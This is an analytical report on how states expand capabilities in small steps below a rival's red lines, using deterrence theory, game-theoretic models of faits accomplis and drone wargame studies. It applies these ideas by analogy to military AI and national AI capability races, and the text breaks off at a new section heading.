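# Expanding AI capabilities near a rival's red lines: how small steps avoid or provoke escalation

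## Red lines, small steps and who must decide to escalate

States in a dispute often expand their capabilities in steps that are each too small to justify a forceful response. In a hypothetical case, two states claim the same stretch of sea. One sends in an uncrewed, autonomous patrol boat that chooses its own course and reports what it sees. It then adds another boat each month, and its rival protests every time. The rival could sink a boat, but one boat is not worth the risk of war. Two years later, twenty-four boats patrol the area and the rival's fishermen have stopped going there, even though fighting would not have made sense on any single day.

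Scholars of deterrence have studied moves of this kind since the early Cold War, mostly in disputes over territory. The historical cases behind their theories are evidence of how governments react to small changes, but none involved AI, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy.

### Red lines and the space beneath them

A red line is a limit that a state has said it will defend with serious retaliation, or that others believe it will defend that way. Governments declare some of these lines. President Obama threatened to retaliate if Syria's government used chemical weapons, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a chart at the United Nations to mark the limit for Iran's uranium enrichment. These two cases prompted Robinson, Diehl and Pack's *Crossing the Red Line*. Other lines are tacit. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wrote in *Report by Dean Acheson*,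 a 1961 paper for the Kennedy administration, that West Berlin had ultimately been protected by the fear that interfering with the city would bring war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some leaders deliberately keep a line vague. Wittner, in *Whose Red Lines?*, quotes Vladimir Putin warning in April 2021 that Russia would decide where its line lay "in each specific case".

A vague red line can be useful because a rival that does not know where it lies cannot go right up to it. But the rival can also guess wrong, or conclude after a few unpunished violations that there is no line. In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, Gould-Davies would drop the term because it implies defined limits that outsiders could discover and respect. He is probably right about many leaders, who find out what they will fight over only when they have to decide. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), who study how international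 crises turn violent, report some indication that crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages, when the two sides are still signaling their limits through their opening moves.

Writers on AI policy also use "red line" in a different sense. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) uses the term for rules against harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behavior by AI systems acting on their own. Breaking one of these rules need not lead any foreign government to threaten retaliation, and a company that followed them all could still build something that a foreign government would fight to stop.

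Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A government can therefore escalate by doing something that it considers trivial. The gray zone is coercive activity between ordinary peacetime competition and armed conflict. States that operate there can use measures short of war to stretch the thresholds that rivals have negotiated, stated or merely come to expect, as RAND (2016) described in a study for the US military.

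*Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two forms of deterrence. The essay, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about a proposal to deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Deterrence by denial discourages a move by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a state arms a threatened ally. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as sanctions, that would leave the other side worse off even if its move succeeded. Small steps are hard to deter by punishment because the threat must be large enough to hurt, yet believable as a response to something as minor as one boat.

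Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for the means to do so. It makes catastrophe less likely, but it may also make small steps more tempting, because a government has less reason to hold back a patrol boat if it does not expect sending it to start a nuclear war.

### Slices of salami

The term "salami tactics" comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, in the late 1940s. He claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose books of the 1960s still shape strategists' thinking about deterrence, applied the idea to the superpowers. He wrote that an intruder can begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge the intrusion by degrees,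 so that the defender never faces the sudden challenge it had promised to answer. Schelling added that a careful intruder makes sure it can disown the probe, and if it meets resistance, it pretends that the trespass was a mistake or unauthorized. An intruder that uses an autonomous boat can also blame a software fault.

The political scientist Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, quotes both men and complains that later scholars used the term without defining it precisely. He defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation, and he builds this definition from four features.

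One feature of salami tactics is an enduring rivalry. Two states that have competed for decades treat any gain by the other as a loss and worry about where it will lead, so a patrol boat matters more to them than it would to states without that history. Another feature is the fait accompli, a change made without the rival's consent, which the rival must either accept or take risks to reverse. The change must also be limited in scope, which in Maass's account means that the loss is too minor to be worth recovering. The last feature is the prospect of repetition. The repetition need not be planned, since a state may take another step after noticing that the last one went unpunished, and a failed attempt still counts as salami tactics. This makes the defender's judgment difficult, because the first of twenty-four boats looks the same as a boat sent alone, and a defender that turns it back may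 never learn whether a second was coming.

### Who has to fire first

Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the fait accompli with a robbery. An armed robber meets a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot him and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the man will not attack an armed robber to get it back. This fait accompli requires no believable threat beforehand, although one helps the robber keep the wallet.

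The grab shifts the decision to break the peace from the challenger to the defender. Schelling called this the last-mover disadvantage, according to *By Fait Accompli* (Hakse, 2019), a master's thesis on Russia's seizures in Ukraine. The thesis also cites Clausewitz's remark that an aggressor is always peace-loving and would prefer to take a country unopposed. On that view, the defender starts the war, in the narrow sense that there is no war until it resists.

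During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, each side in turn left the other to decide whether to escalate. In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of occupied Germany, despite repeated Soviet protests. The historian Ernest May (1998) notes that the reform stopped the Soviets from extracting further reparations from those zones. Within days the Soviets cut the roads and railways into West Berlin, without attacking anyone. The Americans would have had to use force to reopen the route, and Generals Lucius Clay and Curtis LeMay proposed sending an armed convoy that would open fire if Soviet troops tried to stop it. Washington vetoed the plan, according to The Past's *The bridge that saved a city*, with about 2.5 million Soviet soldiers still in Europe and an election coming.

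The Western powers flew supplies into West Berlin instead. The Soviets then had to choose between shooting down transport planes full of food and coal and letting the blockade fail, and they let it fail. According to ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, planes eventually carried more into the city than trains had before. The Militärhistorisches Museum Gatow judges that the planners of both the blockade and the airlift deliberately kept them below the threshold of military conflict.

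In this literature, a "small" move is one that involves little violence and gives the defender a weak case for using force. The stakes can still be very large, as they were in cutting off a city of more than two million people. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, but *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) counts only one Ukrainian casualty. A fait accompli can also be a single abrupt act rather than a series of steps. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956.

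### How often states get away with it

Altman counted territorial gains since the First World War and found that states were roughly nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. The result surprised a field that had mostly studied threats. Hakse reports Altman's counts as 112 land grabs and 13 successfully coerced transfers between 1918 and 2016.

Land grabs are still risky. Of the 88 that Altman had identified for the years up to 2007, 27 led to war. Island grabs have led to war less often, and of the 36 that Altman lists since 1918, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands did so. These rates make the tactic look somewhat safer than it is, because governments choose moments when they expect no fight, and no dataset includes the grabs they decided against. Colas, drawing on the same research, adds that a vigorous military response during the grab is often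 enough to make it fail.

The data also mostly cover single land grabs. Since 1918 only a handful of states have repeatedly taken land from the same neighbor in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s and several claimants in the Spratly Islands. The territorial record therefore supports the claim that a limited fait accompli often works, but it provides much less evidence about whether a long series of them does, which is what matters in the case of the patrol boats.

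*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two states. Altman concludes that gray areas let a challenger gain without provoking war. Hakse objects that it is hard to tell whether a defender relented because the line was unclear or because it feared war whatever the line. Governments can draw clearer lines, but this would not help if defenders relent out of fear. The two-thirds figure alone cannot settle the matter, because the places that states quarrel over tend to have unclear borders anyway.

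### Four weaknesses in a red line

Altman describes a crisis as "a game of finding ways to advance without attacking" more than a contest of nerve. The challenger looks for a flaw in the defender's red line, which can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. These flaws are usually a matter of degree, and a line often has more than one. The two cases Altman studied in depth, Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, include examples of all four.

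An arbitrary line could as easily run somewhere else. Schelling thought that durable limits rest on some conspicuous feature, so that the defender can ask, "If not here, where?" The difference between firing and not firing is conspicuous in this way. The line of the American naval quarantine of Cuba had no such feature. It ran along an arc about 500 nautical miles from the island, and a ship just inside the arc was no more dangerous than one just outside, so President Kennedy could let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, sail through without seeming to give anything up.

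A red line is imprecise when its wording is unclear. In September 1962 Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing "offensive" weapons in Cuba. The Soviets replied that everything they sent was for defense, and Nikita Khrushchev was still disputing the word's meaning in his letters at the height of the crisis. After he agreed to withdraw the missiles, the two governments kept arguing over whether light bombers also counted as offensive.

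A line is incomplete when it leaves open another route to what the defender wants to prevent. The Western garrisons in Berlin made an armed assault on the city very dangerous for the Soviets, but the Soviets could still try to squeeze the garrisons out by putting a barrier across a road. That barrier was incomplete too, because it left the air routes open.

A line is unverifiable if the defender cannot see whether its rival has crossed it. The Soviets secretly shipped missiles and some 41,000 troops to Cuba, far more troops than American intelligence believed were there. Crews were already building the missile sites when a U-2 spy plane photographed them on October 14. The crisis that followed is also a reason not to treat the list as instructions, because the Soviets exploited both the vague wording and the poor visibility, and the two sides came closer to nuclear war than either had intended.

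### The AI steps

Four kinds of AI step matter for rivals near each other's red lines, and they differ in what an outsider can see. Altman did not write about AI, so this report infers from his categories which weakness goes with each step.

Fielding an uncrewed system is the most visible step. It may involve little AI, since a person on shore can steer many uncrewed boats. A rival can photograph and count the boats, so the main difficulty is less verification than the fact that existing expectations don't fully cover them. Governments settled most of their expectations about attacks and incursions with crews and soldiers in mind, and those expectations fit an empty boat badly. A government could announce a ceiling on the number of boats, but the ceiling would be arbitrary, and the government would have to explain why it tolerated twelve boats but would fight over a thirteenth.

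A software update might let a remotely controlled vessel choose its own course, or follow other ships without human approval, while its hull and radar stay the same. Photographs would not reveal the change, and a rival would have almost no way to verify it. The step can also be larger than it looks, because an operator can update a whole fleet overnight.

Imprecise wording is probably the main weakness of red lines on AI surveillance and targeting. Suppose a military first uses AI to sort satellite images, then to rank the objects in them, and then to recommend which ones to strike, with an officer approving each recommendation in a few seconds. A rival that had warned against "AI targeting" would struggle to say which of these changes crossed its line. It would also find it hard to learn that any of them had happened.

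The last kind of step, training a more capable model or putting an existing one to wider use, has every weakness on the list. MIRI argues that AI's help to AI researchers will grow smoothly, so a rival could hardly ever justify claiming that a line had been crossed at a particular moment. It compares the problem to salami slicing around Ukraine and Taiwan. Any threshold on that curve is arbitrary. It is also imprecise, because a model trained to program well will probably be better at AI research too, whatever the company intended. A limit on training is incomplete because it does not cover running ten times as many copies of an existing model. A foreign government would also have to verify from a distance what the developers themselves cannot predict, since a model's abilities can keep growing after training, when engineers give it new tools and methods.

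Unlike a land grab, training a model in a company's own country takes no territory and blocks no road. The rival government loses only relative position, whereas Truman had a right of passage to defend when the roads to Berlin were blocked. To undo the step, the rival would have to sabotage or bomb a data center on foreign soil.

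## How large a step a rival will accept

Altman's counts show that states often get away with limited faits accomplis, but not how small a step has to be or why a defender that can see a whole series coming would let the first one pass. Political scientists have used game theory to study both questions. Their models reduce a dispute to a few numbers, so they describe actual governments poorly, but they show what the answers depend on. The main models deal with territory and weapons programs, and none of them includes AI.

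### One percent at a time

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, the political scientist James Fearon (1996) imagined two states that divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land. In each round, State 1 chooses its share and takes it as a fait accompli. State 2 either accepts the new division or goes to war. A war eliminates one state, and the winner keeps all the resources from then on.

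State 1 wins a war with probability p(x), where x is the share it held in the previous round. If State 2 fights at once, State 1 has not had time to use what it just took. If State 2 accepts the loss, State 1 turns the new resources into military strength, and State 2 is less likely to win a war in the next round. Land is therefore valuable in itself and also because it makes the next gain easier.

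The model has two more quantities. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. State 2's cost of war, c2, is measured in units where holding everything for one round is worth 1. With δ at 0.9, holding everything forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a state with half the resources wins half the time. Suppose State 1 takes a slice of size s. State 2 loses s this round, and its chance of winning a war also falls by s, so it is worse off by s in every later round, even if it fights next time. Its total loss is s/(1−δ). In return, State 2 puts off the war by a round. A war cost of c2 next round weighs only δ × c2 today, so the delay saves it c2(1−δ). State 1 takes the slice that makes the loss equal to the saving, s = c2(1−δ)².

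With δ = 0.9 and c2 = 1, the delay saves 0.1 and the loss is ten times the slice, so State 1 can take up to 0.01, or 1 percent. If the division starts out even, fighting now gives State 2 a half chance of 10, minus a cost of 1, for a value of 4. If State 2 accepts the 1 percent loss, it gets 0.49 this round and can fight in the next, when fighting will be worth 3.9, or 3.51 discounted to today. That also totals 4, so it accepts. If State 1 had taken 2 percent, accepting would have been worth only 3.9, and State 2 would have gone to war.

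The same arithmetic applies in the next round, and by Fearon's formula a state that starts at 50 percent takes everything in 50 rounds, though it could probably finish sooner. Once State 1 holds 90 percent, State 2 has a one-in-ten chance of winning 10, an expected gain of 1, and would lose 1 by fighting. War is then worth nothing to State 2, so it has no reason to refuse a demand for the rest. Fearon remarks that at some point a weak state prefers to "go out of business" quietly.

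Both states know all the numbers, and State 2 can foresee its own end from the first round, but it accepts each step because fighting would never leave it better off. Foresight does make State 2 accept smaller losses in each round. If the land had no effect on military strength, State 1 could take 10 percent at once and would then stop. Because the land does affect military strength, State 2 tolerates a loss of only 1 percent per round. After ten rounds State 1 has taken 10 percent, and it continues to take more.

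State 1 can take larger steps when war is costlier. If c2 were 2, it could take 2 percent a round. Greater patience reduces the step, so at δ = 0.95 it is a quarter of a percent and the same conquest takes 200 rounds.

The 50 rounds are not a forecast. When p(x) = x, neither state ever prefers fighting to keeping its present share permanently, so State 1 advances only because it moves first and the other state has to respond. Fearon shows that under other bargaining rules the same two states could end up with almost any division. Small states also sometimes fight when the model predicts they would give in, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. Fearon suggests that such states may be defending a reputation or hoping for outside help, or that their leaders may have different incentives from their citizens, none of which his model includes.

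### When the advance stops and when it speeds up

The outcome depends on how sharply military strength responds to resources, which Fearon ties to the offense-defense balance. Where defense has the advantage, a state needs far more resources than its rival to be confident of winning, so p(x) has a gentle slope. With a slope of 0.5, a state holding 60 percent of the resources has only a 55 percent chance of victory. Where offense has the advantage, the slope is steeper, and at 1.5 the same share gives a 65 percent chance.

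With the gentle slope, State 1's advance stops at 70 percent. State 2 still has a 40 percent chance of winning a war there, so fighting is worth 3 to it, the same as living with 30 percent forever. State 2 therefore has no reason to give up any more. If State 1 started at 80 percent, it would have to give some back, because State 2 would rather fight than live with 20 percent.

The steep slope also has a balancing point, at 30 percent, but it is unstable. If State 1 holds a little less than that, it has to keep making concessions until it has almost nothing, and if it holds a little more, it keeps gaining. Starting from 50 percent, its first step is about 0.7 percent, and each step is about 3.4 percent larger than the one before.

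Fearon's formulas, with δ = 0.9 and c2 = 1 as before, give these shares for State 1:

| Round | Defense favored (slope 0.5) | Even (slope 1) | Offense favored (slope 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 20 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 25 | 68% | 75% | 77% |
| 40 | 70% | 90% | 100% |

For the first ten rounds, State 1 gains fastest in the case where it will eventually have to stop. State 2 can accept larger losses there because each one weakens it only a little. Where offense has the advantage, State 2 resists harder at first, and State 1's early steps are the smallest of the three cases. In this model, a government that judged the danger by the pace of its rival's first few steps would therefore mistake the less dangerous case for the more dangerous one.

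These results are more robust than the 50-round conquest. The broad pattern is that power evens out when defense is favored and concentrates on one side when offense is favored. Fearon proves that this pattern holds under almost any bargaining rule that lets both states fight in every round, assuming that shares move in only one direction. He also notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons favor the defense among the major powers. If they are right, one nuclear power's small-step advance against another should slow and eventually stop.

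### Why jumps in power lead to war

War never happens in the basic model, because State 1 can always find a step small enough for State 2 to accept. Fearon then looks for conditions under which war could happen, concentrating on stakes that can't be finely divided and on sudden jumps in power. He sets aside leaders who enjoy gambling with their country's survival, since he doubts that many states have had them.

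Some disputed goods can only be divided into large pieces. In a chain of islands, for example, a state may gain nothing from taking half an island or the water in between. If the smallest piece is 5 percent of the total, State 2 in the first example would fight to keep it. A State 1 that is content with its half will leave that piece alone, and the division will stay as it is. War follows when State 1 is dissatisfied, which in Fearon's sense means that it would rather fight than keep its present share permanently. However small the smallest piece is, a State 2 that cares enough about the future will go to war over it when it faces a dissatisfied rival.

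A jump in power causes war in a different way. Fearon's example has two states with capitals at opposite ends of a territory and a river halfway between them. Each state is safe as long as it holds its own bank. If one gets across, it can quickly conquer the rest, so its chance of winning jumps to certainty as soon as it takes any land on the far side.

Suppose State 1 has become the better fighter and would win a war from its own bank 70 percent of the time, and that each side loses 1 by fighting. Fighting is worth 6 to State 1, while keeping its half is worth only 5, so it is dissatisfied. Fighting is worth 2 to State 2. A permanent division of 65 to 35 would give them 6.5 and 3.5, and both would prefer it to war. But State 2 knows that State 1 would then be across the river, with nothing to stop it from taking the rest. If State 2 gives up even a small part of its bank, it can count on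 about half a unit this round and nothing afterwards, so it fights.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. State 1 would gain from promising to stop at 65 percent, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisible stakes are fundamentally a commitment problem too, which would reduce Fearon's two exceptions to one.

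Fearon names mountains, border fortifications and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights as real places where such a jump might occur. A jump could also exist only in leaders' minds. His colleague Harrison Wagner suggested to him that people don't think in smooth probabilities but believe they have a chance with what they hold now and would be crushed if they lost any more. If so, a step can start a war because the defender believes it would cause such a jump.

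Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds of winning shifted toward one side between the stages. The declining players started fewer wars when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could make a binding commitment, and when the players could communicate or played repeatedly. The players were not governments, but the experiment could vary the size of the shift while holding everything else fixed, which no historical comparison can do.

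A slow shift can also drive a declining state to attack if it goes on long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in work that Hastey (2020) describes in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. The declining state weighs everything it expects to lose, rather than only the next loss. In Krainin's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever its rival concedes, as a country with a faster-growing economy would, whereas in Fearon's it grows stronger only through what it takes. According to a note in Maass's *Salami Tactics*, Thomas Chadefaux found that Fearon's peaceful result also fails when the two states value the future differently. The claim that a gradual advance never leads to war therefore holds only under fairly special conditions. A large jump is still more dangerous, because the defender has no smaller step to accept.

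### Fear of the next step

Maass's own game centers on the defender's fear of further losses. A state first decides whether to attempt a fait accompli. The attempt lowers the state's payoff by c but takes influence i from its rival, and the state expects later gains worth xS. (Maass's x is a value placed on the future, while Fearon's is a share.) The rival then accepts or retaliates. If it accepts, it loses i and expects to lose a further xR to later steps. Retaliating lowers the rival's payoff by r and inflicts a punishment u on the state, and with probability v it reverses the fait accompli, so the rival avoids both losses.

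An accepting rival loses i + xR. A retaliating rival pays r and still loses i + xR if the reversal fails, which happens with probability 1 − v. Comparing the two, Maass finds that the rival accepts when

r > v(i + xR).

A rival accepts a step when it would lose more by retaliating than it can expect to save. Suppose the step takes 2 units of influence from the rival, retaliating would lose it 4, and retaliation has a 0.3 chance of reversing the step. If the rival fears losing 8 more units in the future, it expects retaliation to save 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 3 units, which is less than 4, so it accepts. If it fears losing 13 more, it expects to save 0.3 × (2 + 13) = 4.5 units, so it retaliates.

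The step is the same in both cases, and making it smaller may not help much. If the state took only half a unit, a rival that feared a future loss of 13 would still expect retaliation to save it 0.3 × 13.5, or slightly more than 4, and would still retaliate. A government thinking mostly about future losses gives little weight to the size of the present step.

Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive and illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819. The first is that the rival would harm itself by retaliating. Spain was losing its Latin American colonies to rebels, and a war with the United States might have ended its empire. The second is that the rival has little chance of reversing the step. American agents and local rebels broke up Spanish authority in one district after another, until General Andrew Jackson's campaign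 of 1818 left Spain with only the fort at St. Augustine.

The third condition is that the step demands little of the state taking it. President Madison began in West Florida by sending one man to encourage an uprising. The fourth is that the rival has little fear of further losses. American leaders tried to ease Spain's fears by blaming private adventurers, claiming self-defense and offering Spain a firm border elsewhere. The last is that the state taking the step expects further gains. Madison's agents had instructions to begin in West Florida and then move east. The United States later renounced Texas in its treaty with Spain, but within a few years it was asking Mexico to move the border set by that treaty.

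The last two conditions are in tension. A state with large ambitions has the most to gain from a first step but also the most to hide. If its rival discovers those ambitions, xR rises, and the rival may respond to the next small step even though it did not respond to the earlier ones.

A state may also go ahead when it expects punishment. In Maass's game, this makes sense if the gains it expects to keep, (1 − v)(i + xS), exceed the combined losses from the step and the punishment, c + u. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably reasoned this way about Crimea in 2014, expecting milder sanctions than he got and judging that nobody would reverse the annexation.

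The game assumes, as a simplification, that the rival gains nothing from punishing the state for its own sake, so the rival never retaliates when reversal is impossible. This makes it more passive than many real rivals, since governments sometimes punish what they cannot undo because allies and other rivals are watching.

### Grabbing, bargaining and sabotage

Fearon's State 1 can only grab, and Maass's state either grabs or does nothing. In a 2016 model by Ahmer Tarar, a dissatisfied state can also open negotiations. Tarar asked why it would seize what it might get by bargaining. According to *Salami Tactics*, his answer is that states are unsure what their rivals would fight for and cannot make binding promises. The balance of power stays fixed in his model, so the model is of little use for analyzing a series of steps that each strengthen the state taking them.

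Hastey combined Tarar's option of a fait accompli with a rising state whose power grows each round, and found that the option makes preventive war more likely. A declining state that expects its rival to seize gains at will has less to gain from continuing to bargain, so an early war looks better. In Fearon's basic model, faits accomplis instead keep the peace. The difference seems to come from the source of the rival's power. Fearon's State 2 can limit its rival's growth by refusing large steps, but Hastey's declining state will fall behind anyway and faces the seizures as well.

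In *Hassling: How States Prevent a Preventive War* (2021), Peter Schram describes a response between acceptance and war, which he calls hassling. A state that hassles uses limited force to slow a rival's growth in power. When Israel discovered in 2007 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, it disabled Syrian air defenses with a cyberattack and bombed the reactor, and no war followed. Schram (2020) uses the operation as an example in *When Deterrence Fails*, where he compares hassling to a steam valve that relieves the pressure toward a preventive war.

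*Hassling as Money Burning*, a theoretical note, gives an indirect reason why low-level conflict, or "hassling", might prevent a larger one. If the hassling would continue even after a war, winning would be worth less, so the declining state has less reason to start the war.

Schram also warns in his 2020 paper that a state can end up worse off by getting better at hassling, because its rival thinks war is less likely and takes larger steps. His example is Iraq, where the United States responded to Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspectors in 1998 with four days of bombing, Operation Desert Fox. Schram argues that this success may have led Saddam to think further limited strikes were the most likely response, though war was still possible, and so to keep gambling until the invasion of 2003. The argument fits the events, but it depends on an interpretation of what Saddam expected,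 and he had other reasons to keep inspectors out.

A state that gets better at hassling can also become too predictable. A rival that cannot tell whether a new reactor would bring an airstrike or an invasion may build less to be safe. Once everyone knows that the airstrike would work, the threat of invasion is no longer believable, and the rival can plan its program around the airstrike. Hassling thus adds a second threshold to the one in Fearon's model, because a step can be small enough to avoid war but large enough to bring sabotage or a limited strike. If the state improves its means of sabotage, its rival may feel freer to approach both thresholds.

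### If the share is AI capability

Fearon's x could stand for a country's share of the world's AI capability, and p(x) for how much that share would affect the outcome of a conflict. Neither Fearon nor Maass proposed this extension of the models. The underlying idea still applies, since AI capability is valuable in itself and may help a country get more of it, but several of the models' assumptions don't.

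AI capability is harder to measure than land. A government could count its rival's advanced chips, compare test scores or estimate how many copies of a model the rival can run, and each method would give a different share of capability. In the worked example, State 2 accepts a step of 1 percent but fights over a step of 2 percent. Nobody can measure national AI capability to within a percentage point, so a state could take a step it believes its rival will accept, only for the rival to judge it too large. The rival could just as easily miss a large step.

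AI capability can also spread by copying. When a company in one country trains a better model, the other country keeps its own models and may be able to steal or reproduce the new one. Whereas Fearon's State 2 permanently loses any province that State 1 takes, a rival that expects to catch up in AI within a year loses much less by waiting, so it should accept larger steps. Copying also weakens the incentive to take the step, because the developer may not keep the advantage it pays for.

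A rival that falls behind may not be able to catch up, however. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. This would resemble Fearon's steep slope, where a slight advantage near the balancing point decides the contest.

Sudden jumps in power are the greatest worry. State 1 in Fearon's model can choose the exact size of its step, but a developer cannot set out to train a model that is exactly 1 percent better, and it learns what the model can do only after training it. Even a modest improvement could sharply increase a country's military power if, for example, it provided a reliable way into a rival's command networks. Researchers disagree about whether AI progress is smooth enough to rule out such jumps.

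The commitment problem in the river example would then apply in full. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival with AI. They find that such a promise is hard to make credible if everyone is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and a government's intentions may change once it is able to dominate others. They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain such power, because the rival then needs only enough reassurance not to attack.

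In Maass's terms, much of the disagreement about AI and war is over xR, the future loss that a rival fears. This loss could be enormous even if the danger is imaginary, since a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would have the same reason to act as one that was right. It could also be close to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that a state is unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. That is a good reason to doubt that training runs will provoke an attack while leaders remain unconvinced. The argument is less reassuring if a demonstration suddenly convinces them, because their fear would then jump even if the technology had advanced smoothly.

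Burdette and Demelash also think the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers three scenarios for AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They consider an attack more likely when a state has a monopoly on such AI and wants to keep it than when a state wants to stop a rival from developing it first. If they are right, a country taking small steps to catch up may run a greater risk of being attacked than the country in the lead.

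## Why losing a machine provokes less than losing a crew

In Fearon's and Maass's models, a loss is a number that the defender weighs against the cost of fighting. Real governments also care what kind of loss it was. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

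*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses these two incidents to introduce a theory of restraint. An uncrewed system puts none of its owner's people at risk, so the owner sends it more readily. The other side, expecting a mild reaction, shoots it down more readily. The owner then has less reason to retaliate, partly because it could bear another such loss and partly because losing a machine causes less anger. Anger makes people accept more risk when they take revenge. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, since its rival has no captured pilot to show on television.

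States already behave somewhat like this. Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace with crewed aircraft, but it sent several drones across the border in 2017. Lin-Greenberg (2019) notes in *Game of Drones* that China routinely flies drones near islands it disputes with Japan. In 2026, a Chinese drone flew over Taiwan-held Pratas. People on the ground operated the drones in the experiments and in the main case below, so the evidence is about having no crew on board, and we can infer very little from it about AI.

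### Seven teams and a lost plane

Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Labs in the fall of 2017. About half of the players had worked in air defense or with drones. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations center and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

The scenario involved a border dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. For four teams, the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone. For the other three, it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane that does a similar job, and its crew of four died. Lin-Greenberg kept the rest of the scenario identical so that he could compare the teams. Wargames usually give every player the same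 information, which makes it hard to tell what caused a decision.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike:

- One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack.
- One wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft systems from the disputed area, and planned fighter escorts for future drones. It also threatened force if Katunia did it again.
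- One sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level of US forces and flew another reconnaissance mission.
- One staged a show of force near the disputed area.

Two of these teams left the wreckage where it was, and one asked for it back. The fourth would have sent forces to recover or destroy it, but only "if easy".

All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. One chose military hangars, hoping to weaken Katunia without killing many people. Another chose a single missile launcher, which an aircraft could hit from Dakastan's side of the border. The third planned to attack any Katunian forces that tried to stop it from recovering the bodies. Two of the three were ready to send troops into Katunia to retrieve the bodies.

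The split is a little less clear-cut than it looks. Two teams retaliated, but Lin-Greenberg (2019) writes in his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, that the third held off on punitive strikes and would have used force only to protect the recovery of its dead.

The players' discussions fit the theory fairly well. Those who had lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. But three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, and some players feared that Katunia would attack a crewed plane next. In Maass's terms, the drone itself was a small loss, but there was still some fear of later losses.

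The teams that lost a crew also showed some restraint. One settled on hitting a single missile launcher after its members disagreed about how to respond. A cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and use them only if Katunia's behavior did not change. An aviator insisted on hitting the launcher, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers or the command system behind them.

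Seven teams are too few to support statistical conclusions. If the true chance of a strike after a drone loss were one in four, four teams in a row would still hold back about a third of the time. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. Some read that a drone had gone down, while others read about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose among doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force and a limited airstrike on the missile site.

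On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths cannot fully explain the difference. Firing at a crewed aircraft may itself be a provocation because it shows a willingness to kill, whether or not the pilot survives.

In a separate survey of 78 officers in the dissertation, 57 percent chose a limited airstrike when the pilot died, 32 percent when US forces rescued the pilot, 26 percent when the rival captured the pilot and 21 percent when the aircraft was a drone. Each group had only about 20 officers, so the difference between the results for a rescued pilot and a drone is two people. A larger survey of 1,609 members of the American public provides stronger evidence. On a scale from 1 (no action) to 5 (a strike), their average response was about 2.6 for a drone, 3.2 for a rescued pilot and 3.5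 for a dead one.

### The strike that Trump called off

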